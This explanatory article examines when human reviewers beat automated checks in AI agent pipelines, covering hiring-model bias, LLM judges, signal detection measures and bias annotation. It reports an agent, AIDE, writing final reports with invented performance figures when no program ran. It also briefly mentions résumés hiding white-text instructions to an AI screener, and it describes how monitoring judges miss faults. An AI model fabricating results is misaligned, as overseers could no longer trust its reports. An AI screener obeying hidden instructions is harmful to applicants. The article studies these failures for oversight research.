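# When human reviewers outperform automated checks in AI agent pipelines

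## Agent pipelines, automated checks and the roles people can take

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes a series of actions to reach a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. An agent's work moves through a pipeline, the sequence of steps from data and instructions to a delivered result. One agent may carry out every step, or several may share them. Any step can go wrong, so the people who run pipelines add checks. An automated check is a test that runs without a person. A pipeline has a human in the loop when a person uses their judgement as part of the process before the result takes effect.

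Human review and automated checks are both in wide use. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 agent systems in live or pilot use. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to validate outputs, 52% had a language model grade them and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods. About two thirds of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the answers describe practice in 2025.

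A person's time costs far more than a machine's, so a human check is worth paying for mainly where it finds faults that cheaper checks miss. Following one pipeline from end to end helps show where that might be.

### An agent that builds a hiring model

Suppose a company receives thousands of job applications and asks an agent to build a model that scores them. Agents of this sort exist. *Data Agents* (2026) describes a design with separate agents for finding data, cleaning it, choosing a model, training it and evaluating it, without human intervention. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) studies systems in which the user supplies raw data and a description in plain language. The agent tries out candidate programs and returns the one that predicts best on data it held back from training.

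The hiring agent begins with the company's past applications and a column showing whom the company hired. It treats "hired" as meaning "suitable", and here the trouble starts. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that such a label records a chain of events. A recruiter had to see the application, then act on it, and only then could the company make a choice:

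P(hired) = P(seen) × P(invited, if seen) × P(chosen, if seen and invited)

If recruiters open 80% of the applications from one group and 40% from another, equally able group, and treat everyone alike after that, the second group's hiring rate will be half the first's. A model that fits these records perfectly has learned the recruiters' tendency to open fewer applications from the second group. In a related case, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 news report that Amazon's internal recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

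The agent might delete the gender column while cleaning the data, but this has limited effect because other columns carry the same information. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, gives many examples, including names and spoken languages, which correlate with migration background, and employment gaps, which are more common among women, who do more of the caring at home. Changing what the agent predicts does not necessarily help either. If it predicts how long a person will stay in the job, it gives lower scores to groups that leave sooner because they face more harassment at work.

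Training can introduce further faults. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the term aggregation bias for a model that lumps together populations it should treat separately. A single scoring model for school-leavers and mid-career engineers might do this. Another fault is data leakage, where training data contain information that won't be available when the decision is made, so the model performs very well in testing but poorly in use. For example, a column of interview dates would reveal which applicants got an interview, since only they have a date.

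In the last stage, deployment, the company picks a cut-off score, connects the model to its other software and has recruiters read the top of the list. Testing each part separately is not enough to rule out discrimination. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) observe in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that a résumé parser may show no bias when tested alone but still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off.

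### What each automated check can see

The simplest automated check is a fixed rule, such as requiring every application to have a date or every score to be no higher than 100. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Khurana (2026) builds data pipelines with "schema contracts", which specify the form of the data each stage must pass to the next, and adds rules that detect silent corruption. Rules are fast and take little compute, but they catch only the problems their author foresaw. A rule that flags blank columns will still pass a column of manager ratings that are complete and well-formed but prejudiced.

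A software test runs the code and compares the actual result with the expected one. Richter and colleagues report that in some runs of an agent called AIDE, no program executed successfully, yet the agent still wrote final reports with invented performance figures. A test that loaded the finished model and scored ten résumés would have exposed this at once. Such a test cannot show whether a working model favours the right people.

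Group fairness metrics come closer to that. A common one is the disparate impact ratio:

ratio = selection rate of the protected group ÷ selection rate of the reference group

If a hiring model passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule" used in the US, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The ratio depends heavily on which groups someone chooses to compare, as Galdón-Clavell (2026) found in *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of a real hiring pipeline at Barcelona's public employment agency. Men and women fared alike overall across some 497,000 pairings of candidate and vacancy, but the ratio for women was 0.786 at shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, and 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the pipeline, which no comparison among the candidates present would reveal.

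A metric that compares how often the model accepts suitable applicants from each group has a further weakness, because the label determines who counts as suitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, in general, standard validation tests whether a model predicts the proxy but cannot test whether the proxy measures what matters.

Someone also has to ask for the metric. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, reviewed 23 model-building agent systems. The systems' developers evaluated all 23 on task performance but only one on fairness. Richter and colleagues had AIDE build a skin-cancer classifier seven times for each of four instructions. When the instruction left fairness out, or said only "Be fair towards skin tone", the resulting programs computed no fairness metric and never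 used the skin-tone column. Three of seven programs tracked the metric when the instruction named it. All seven did when the instruction also suggested remedies, but the classifier became no fairer. AIDE was running on OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, so newer agents may well find better remedies. The models' age less easily explains why the programs didn't measure fairness unless the instruction named a metric.

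A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort items into classes. In the hiring pipeline, it might flag résumés that hide instructions to the AI screener, such as an instruction in white text to award full marks. Zhao and Wei describe a system that first runs a lightweight detector, tuned to miss very little, and then has a language model verify whatever it flags. A classifier flags items that resemble its examples, so whoever labelled those examples decided what counts as a fault.

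An LLM judge, a language model that grades or flags another model's work, can check the widest range of material. It can read a plan, a log or a written justification, while the other checks need numbers or code. Du and colleagues used an LLM judge to score each decision in a model-building pipeline from 0 to 100, on criteria that included the risk of data leakage. It detected faulty decisions with an F1 score of 0.919 out of 1. F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of flags that were correct. The result is strong, but the researchers planted the faults themselves, and planted faults may be easier to spot than the ones agents make.

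Tests on hiring itself are more mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. The models generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better when they gave a numerical score than when they answered pass or fail. When they compared two résumés, the order of presentation significantly changed which one won. The models showed little or no bias based on applicants' names. Their stated reasons often diverged from their decisions, so a model's explanation is poor evidence that its decision is sound.

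### Where people fit in

People can enter the same pipeline at five points, and the work differs a good deal from one to the next.

| Role | When the person acts | What the person judges in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias annotator | Before training, or when measuring outputs | Whether a past manager's comment on an applicant is biased |
| Reviewer of decisions | While the model is in use | Whether the model was right to reject this applicant |
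| Outcome validator | When the agent delivers its work | Whether the finished model is correct and fit to use |
| Plan critic | Before the agent starts | Whether "hired in the past" is a sensible thing to predict |
| Action approver | While the agent works | Whether the agent may send these 400 rejection emails |

An early mistake is easy to fix if the plan critic catches it. The outcome validator sees it only after the agent has built everything else on it, and the reviewer of decisions encounters it separately in each applicant's case.

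Some software already has several of these roles built in. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025), shows the user an editable plan and waits for them to accept it before acting. It asks for approval of high-stakes actions along the way, and at the end it lets the user trace each step behind the answer. Having a person approve every click would defeat the purpose of automation, so designers need a rule for when to escalate a case, or pass it from the automated process to a person. A typical rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, when the agent cannot undo the action, or when the cost exceeds a set budget.

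A human reviewer's presence alone does not ensure effective oversight. Zhao and Wei say the reviewer should be competent to make the decision and able to request information, override the system or stop it. They add that "passive approval is not meaningful oversight".

### The FAIRTOPIA proposal

In *FAIRTOPIA*, a June 2025 position paper, Vakali and Dimitriadis propose having agents monitor fairness and involving people around them. They argue that engineers usually look for bias after the fact, stage by stage, with statistics that leave out the human prejudice behind the data. They would add two layers around the ordinary AI pipeline. One is a knowledge base, made largely of knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), that would connect psychologists' knowledge of biased thinking with computer scientists' knowledge of biased models. The other contains three agents: a planner for the data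 stage, an action agent for modelling and an optimizer for deployment.

In the hiring example, the planner might turn the goal "shortlist equally qualified men and women at similar rates" into guardrails, such as a ban on predicting length of stay. The action agent would choose and run methods within those guardrails, and the optimizer would assess the result and revise the plan. The paper's Algorithm 1 sets out the cycle:

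1. Create the three agents, copy the task into the current plan and set a counter, t, to zero.
2. The planner takes the fairness goals and the plan, and produces guardrails.
3. The action agent takes the guardrails and the plan, and recommends a best outcome.
4. If that outcome fails the fairness goals, a self-criticism step reworks it using the knowledge graphs and a library of tools.
5. The optimizer takes the outcome, reflects on it and improves the plan.
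6. Add one to t, and go back to step 2 for as long as the loop condition holds.

As printed, the loop continues while the optimizer fails on the goals *or* t is below the maximum number of trials. It would therefore never stop if the system never met its goals, and would use every trial even if the system met them on the first round. The intended word is presumably "and", which would end the loop on success or at the limit.

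That repair exposes a bigger gap, which is that the algorithm never calls a person. With "and", the loop can reach its limit before the goals are met. That is the obvious time to call someone, but the algorithm just returns its best outcome. People appear only in the surrounding text, as bias annotators, validators of algorithms and outcomes, and critics of plans. They are supposed to step in only when the guardrails indicate a need, but the algorithm has no variable for that signal.

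Vakali and Dimitriadis make two promises about these people. The first is that they will "perform tasks in which they are more efficient than AI". Dividing work this way requires some means of measuring who is more efficient at what. The second is that their involvement "will not reduce automation". Vakali and Dimitriadis report no experiment on either promise, and they concede that finding the best way to involve people needs more research. They raise and answer three objections: that agents are still experimental, that nobody can model the link between human and machine bias, and that the field is too young for standards. None of these objections concerns whether people would do the checks better.

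### An argument with four premises

Together, the promises amount to a claim that people can improve an agent pipeline by checking its work while the pipeline stays automated. Many designers who have never heard of FAIRTOPIA rely on the same idea when they add a review step to an automated system. This idea depends on four premises, any of which could be false.

1. *People do some checks better than machines.* This fails if, in every role, some automated check catches at least the faults that people catch and raises no more false alarms.
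2. *They keep that advantage when the checking is routine.* This fails if a reviewer who does well on twenty résumés in a study does no better than the machine on the two-thousandth, through fatigue or through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.
3. *The pipeline can tell which cases need them.* This fails if the important faults are silent defects, which pass every automated check in place. A hiring model that confidently rejects good applicants gives an escalation rule nothing to react to.
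4. *Those cases are few enough for the work to stay automated.* This fails if people end up doing much of the work again, though how much is too much depends on what one means by automation. At six minutes each, 10,000 applications take 1,000 hours to read. Escalating 2% of them costs 20 hours, and escalating 40% costs 400.

The third and fourth premises are in tension. A pipeline that escalates cases more readily lets fewer faulty ones through but sends more sound ones to its reviewers. In the extreme, it escalates every case, so it no longer needs to identify the hard ones, and the company is back to reading every application by hand.

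## What it means for a person to outperform an automated check

Whether a person outperforms an automated check depends on how performance is measured. Several measures are in common use, and a person can do better than the check on one and worse on another.

### Recall, false alarms and added recall

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. An automated check flags 40 of the faulty outputs and 95 of the sound ones. A person who goes through the same outputs, without seeing the check's results, flags 30 faulty outputs and 19 sound ones. Recall is the share of real faults that a checker catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags:

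recall = faulty items flagged ÷ all faulty items

false-alarm rate = sound items flagged ÷ all sound items

| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags that are correct | Outputs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 80% | 10% | 30% | 89.5% |
| Person | 60% | 2% | 61% | 96.1% |
| A check that never flags anything | 0% | 0% | none to count | 95.0% |

The automated check has higher recall, but the person does better on the other three measures. Overall accuracy, in the last column, is a poor measure when faults are rare, because a check that flags nothing scores higher than one that catches 40 of 50 faults.

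A company that already runs the automated check needs to know how many of the check's ten missed faults the person would find. Added recall is the share of all faults that a second checker catches and the first one missed. If 8 of the person's 30 catches are new, the two together find 48 of the 50 faults, or 96%. If only 1 is new, they find 41, or 82%, and the company has paid someone to read 1,000 outputs to find one extra fault. The person's own recall is 60% in both cases. If the two made their mistakes independently, the person would find 60% of the missed faults, which is six. Finding eight means the person is unusually good at catching the faults that the check misses, while finding one means the two miss mostly the same faults.

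So adding the weaker checker can help a lot or hardly at all. The premise holds if people find faults that no automated check finds at a comparable rate of false alarms, even if people find fewer faults overall. But a second checker can also add false alarms. In the example, the two together would wrongly flag between 95 and 114 sound outputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and AI models' answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three online raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.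 Errors by people and models also coincided less than errors by Sonnet and Google's Gemini (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.60), so the raters were a better complement to Sonnet than a second model would have been. However, the study deliberately used tasks on which models scored below 70%, which left people more room to help than they would have on easier work.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the AI reviewers' points, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and most of those were correct. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the human reviewers' points and 59% of their best points, those that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported. Only people raised the other 41% or so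 of the best human points. The AI reviewers were also much more likely to repeat one another than human reviewers were, though this may be partly because each AI review was limited to five points, which would push them all towards the most obvious problems. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may leave less for people to add.

Kim and colleagues' results also depend on the measure. GPT-5.2 had a higher share of points that were correct, significant and well supported than the best human reviewer of each paper (60% against 48%), but it scored lower on correctness alone (86% against 92%).

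### Ability to tell faulty from sound, and readiness to flag

In the worked example, the person caught fewer faults than the automated check. They may have found faults harder to recognise, or they may have recognised them just as well but wanted to be surer before flagging one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two explanations. In this theory, every item gives the checker some impression of how faulty it is. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but some sound items seem more faulty than some items that really are, so the checker sets a threshold and flags everything above it.

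*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound one. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means more reluctance to flag.

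For the automated check, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is 0.22. For the person, d′ is 0.25 + 2.05, or about 2.31 with unrounded values, and c is 0.90. The person is slightly better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, but needs much stronger evidence before flagging one. If they lowered their threshold until their false-alarm rate matched the check's 10%, under the theory their recall would rise to about 85%, above the check's 80%. Telling the person to flag anything doubtful might be enough to reverse the ranking.

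The right threshold for flagging an item depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Flagging makes sense when the chance that the item is faulty, times the harm of missing a fault, exceeds the chance that it is sound, times the harm of a false alarm. If missing a fault is 19 times as bad as a needless second look, any item with more than a 5% chance of being faulty is worth flagging.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using this theory to study the people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight requires detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person may affect a reviewer's sensitivity to errors, readiness to report them, or both. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A reviewer who cannot recognise data leakage needs training or better information,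 whereas one who recognises it but hesitates to report it may only need clearer instructions.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that scoring checkers only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion. The paper recommends including some surprising but true statements in the test and penalizing people who "correct" them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a case where measuring only recall would have hidden a large rise in false alarms. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the evidence, and the researchers varied only the account of how carefully an assistant had checked its work. Across the five models, recall stayed above 99% however detailed that account was. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%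 as the account grew longer, so it rejected nearly everything. The two strongest models, both versions of Claude Opus, barely changed.

### High recall without detection

A checker can even score well on faults it has no means of detecting. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk where a scripted agent handled refund requests correctly. He then planted a single fault in each of several copies of the correct runs, producing 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

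Four of the six fault types, 200 runs in total, left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged. An LLM judge that read only the request and the final reply therefore had no evidence of these faults. Its recall on those four types still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it flagged the same runs equally often when they contained no fault.

The differences between fault types came from where Mohammadi had planted them. The judge flagged correct replies in 13 of 17 full-price refunds, but in none of 50 cases involving expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer orders. Faults that could occur only where a refund was due therefore appeared easiest to catch. Mohammadi exposes this with a measure called paired discrimination:

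paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the same runs without the fault

Paired discrimination was zero on all four fault types. In a rerun on newer software for running the model, the judge's recall on these faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination remained zero.

The same model did far better when it could read every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It was still poor at noticing invented promises in the agent's reply. It caught one wording every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99%, but it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

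False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most runs are sound. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct. At the rates he observed, all of the step-checking judge's flags would be correct. That judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, and at that rate only 55% of its flags would be correct.

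Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might well catch the invented promises. But no model can detect a fault elsewhere in the run from a reply that the fault left unchanged. If a human reviewer who reads the full log outperforms an automated judge that reads only the final reply, the extra evidence may explain the difference. A fair comparison should use the best automated check with access to the same evidence, and should also test the reviewer on runs without faults.

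### Estimating how many faults a check has missed

Companies often report the share of outputs that a check flags as if it were the share that are faulty. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen dealt with the same problem in medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts for both:

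true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose an LLM judge flags 4% of an agent's outputs as faulty, with a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The estimated true fault rate is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ (0.20 − 0.01), or about 16%, four times the reported figure. At that rate, about 158 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and 842 are sound. The judge catches about 32 of the faulty outputs and misses the other 126. It also wrongly flags about 8 of the sound ones, which brings the total to 40 flags, or 4% of the outputs.

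The formula requires the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a sample of cases labelled by both people and the judge. People can be useful even when they review only a small part of the work, because their labels show how far to trust the automated check on the rest. For example, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of criticisms made the same point. They labelled 164 pairs by hand, found that the model had a recall of 87% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and used these rates to correct their results.

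Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when a judge is so weak that its recall approaches its false-alarm rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of 3% instead of 1% would lower the estimate from 16% to 6%, and a rate of zero would raise it to 20%. A sample of 100 sound outputs is too small to distinguish these false-alarm rates reliably. Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. In a test with biology questions, doing so led to the confident conclusion that the better of two models was worse.

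If a judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true fault rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case in which an automated check flagged nothing in a batch from a production ordering agent, and a person then confirmed 23 defects in it. In such cases, only independent checking can reveal the fault rate.

### Augmentation and synergy

In the examples so far, the person and the automated check worked separately. In much of the research on people and AI, the person instead sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Success can then mean augmentation, where the person with AI does better than the person alone, or synergy, where the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If a recruiter judges applicants correctly 70% of the time, a model 80% and the recruiter using the model 76%, there is augmentation but no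 synergy, and the company would get the most accurate decisions from the model alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

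One of the experiments they discuss shows both patterns. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This hypothesis would explain why giving a person the final say helped with the birds but hurt with the reviews.

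Those experiments mostly involved AI from before the current generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the results. Its October 26, 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 effect sizes, in 54 experiments, where researchers had also tested the AI alone.

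Augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to establish a benefit. The newer finding rests on more evidence but is still exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they examined.

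An average of −0.35 is a reason not to assume that adding a person improves results, but it is a much weaker guide to any particular check. Over 90% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and the pooled studies measure different things, including speed, accuracy and creative quality. Some combinations do perform better than either people or AI alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, achieved this in fact-checking by using the AI's confidence to combine human and AI ratings.

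Average performance also counts trivial and disastrous errors equally unless the researchers weight them. A reviewer who introduces ten small mistakes but stops an agent from rejecting every applicant over 55 lowers the accuracy figure but is still worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that people may be worth including in radiology and bail decisions if they prevent rare but very serious errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat synergy as the most demanding of three aims for human oversight. The other two are taking over when the AI fails and detecting its errors, and a person can succeed at either without producing synergy.

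Augmentation can rise while added recall falls. Shi and colleagues tested an arrangement in which Gemini divided a task into parts and filled in most of the answers for raters to review. The raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own fell from 36% to 22%. The comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the drop in accuracy on those questions, but it does show that the raters were less useful as a second check on Gemini despite being right more often.

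### Faults with no agreed right answer

Every measure so far requires knowing which outputs are faulty. Mohammadi knew because he planted the faults himself. In real work, human reviewers usually decide which outputs count as faulty, so comparing them with machines is partly circular. If a fault is whatever the reviewers flagged, their recall is 100% by definition, and any real fault that only the machine finds counts as a false alarm.

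Human answer keys contain mistakes. For *Catching One in Five*, two annotators separately labelled the same 80 rounds of conversation. One found 15 defects and the other found 9. They disagreed about eight rounds, and in seven of them one annotator had missed a real defect. Adding reviewers or discussing the disagreements can correct errors like these.

Other disagreements remain even after careful review. Langer and colleagues note that people have to choose a standard of fairness before they can detect unfairness. Suppose a hiring model passes 30% of men and 21% of women, but is equally likely to pass a man and a woman whom the company's records class as suitable. A reviewer who expects similar selection rates will flag the model, and one who expects equal treatment of applicants with equal records will approve it. Both apply their own standard correctly, so whether either made an error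 depends on which standard is used to judge them.

Experts disagree about the quality of research too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses by AI agents contained major errors in method. Three reviewers assessed each analysis using the same criteria, but their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale called AC1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. An AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, an AC1 of 0.52. This doesn't show that the AI was the better judge, because a majority verdict is usually steadier than one person's and so easier to agree with. But the experts agreed so little with one another that it would be just as hard to justify calling the AI's other 12 verdicts errors.

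How much experts agree depends on the question. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. A test of who is better at finding incorrect statements can therefore give a fairly firm result, but when the test is who is better at finding important problems, the result depends heavily on whose ratings serve as the answer key.

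A company can still compare how well people and machines apply a written rule, such as the four-fifths rule for selection rates. Deciding whether that rule is right for this job and these applicants is a separate task, and neither recall nor d′ measures how well anyone does it.

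## People as annotators of bias

A bias annotator reads something, such as an interviewer's notes on an applicant, and labels it biased or not. Developers then use the label to evaluate or train a system. Annotators' labels can therefore affect many applicants, even though annotators don't decide individual cases. If they label remarks about accents as harmless, checks that rely on those labels will let such remarks through.

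Suppose the company wants to check old interview notes for bias before feeding them to its hiring model. It chooses annotators and writes a guideline that defines bias and gives examples. Several annotators then label each note independently, and the company chooses a rule for combining labels that differ. Finally, it uses the labels to estimate how common biased notes are, test an LLM judge or train a classifier.

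*Towards Fair Rankings* (2025) followed these steps with 180 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers labelled documents as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. The researchers added test questions with clear answers and discarded the work of anyone who scored below 80% on them. Three people judged each batch of documents, and the researchers kept the majority label. Agreement was 0.575 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected scale like AC1. Test questions remove careless workers, but they may also remove people who disagree with the researchers about what counts as obvious bias.

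The wording of a guideline can greatly affect how much annotators agree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had people label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. When a pilot used a single question, agreement was 0.175. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for instance by stereotyping them or blaming them for social problems. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha. Most of the remaining disagreement was about the second question.

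### What a fairness metric needs from people

Suppose the company has 1,000 notes about women and 1,000 about men. It could compare them with a ratio:

ratio = share of notes about women that are demeaning ÷ share of notes about men that are demeaning

If annotators mark 60 of the notes about women and 20 of those about men as demeaning, the ratio is 3. The annotators have to judge which notes are demeaning, because the formula only compares their counts. For example, "well spoken" may be praise for someone applying to read the news but a slight to an applicant with a foreign name.

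People also have to decide which harms count. If the company includes notes that assume a mother won't want to travel, the counts might rise to 150 and 30, and the ratio to 5. The choice of groups matters too, as the Barcelona audit showed. Software can compare only the groups that the company's records identify, and few companies record accents, so notes that belittle only women with foreign accents could go unnoticed.

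The same words can be demeaning from one person and friendly from another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups now use among themselves. They recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities and compared their answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used automated detector of toxic language. One post used a British word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur. Perspective's score for that post was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets.

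For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if the author was not Black, and by 0.42 if the author was Black. Perspective scores only the text, so its score is the same in both cases. A current language model that was given the author's identity might do better. But the annotators' agreement on whether a post should be reported never exceeded 0.25, so there was no single community view for a model to match.

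### Labels depend on who gives them

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative annotators also gave these posts lower ratings, but they gave higher toxicity ratings to harmless posts in African American English. Race made less difference. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 on a five-point scale, and white annotators gave them 3.59. A company that recruits a racially mixed panel but ignores beliefs may therefore miss much of what influences the labels.

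A majority vote hides these differences between annotators. If one annotator in six belongs to a group that recognises a certain phrase as an insult, and nobody else does, a random panel of three will include two or more members of that group only about 7% of the time, so the majority will nearly always label the phrase harmless. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 out of 1 by the usual measure but only 0.73 by one that properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

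Gordon and colleagues' system makes the choice of annotators explicit. It learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury, such as six women and six men split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result.

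When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did. Their choices about whose views counted changed 14% of the classifications, though this doesn't show that the new classifications were better. Software can predict the jurors' ratings, but the moderator still has to decide who sits on the jury.

Replacing prejudiced annotators with a machine does not necessarily make labels fairer. Sap and colleagues found evidence of prejudice among annotators, but they also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. A model trained on human labels or human writing can absorb the prejudices of the people who produced them, and nobody can then ask those people what they believe. With a human panel, a company can at least record who the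 annotators are, compare their labels by group and recruit different people.

Asking a language model to answer as a member of some group doesn't solve the problem either. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), with four models and 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models misportrayed the groups and made them look more uniform than the participants' own answers did. The four models are now old, but the researchers argue that these flaws come from how developers train language models, so newer models trained the same way should share them. Gordon and colleagues' system avoids part of the problem by learning from individuals' recorded labels rather than from a description of their group.

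### Labels from people and from language models

The case for using models began with cost. According to Hakimi and colleagues, a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than crowd workers on several tasks, at about one thirtieth of the cost. The study measured accuracy against labels from trained annotators. Most later studies of bias address the same question with newer models.

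In one of the most direct comparisons, Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on labels from people or from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and tested them all against the majority labels of a human panel. A human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about 0.1 cents. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from either source did about equally well. Three of the four types of classifier did better with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, than with 3,800 human labels, which cost $316.

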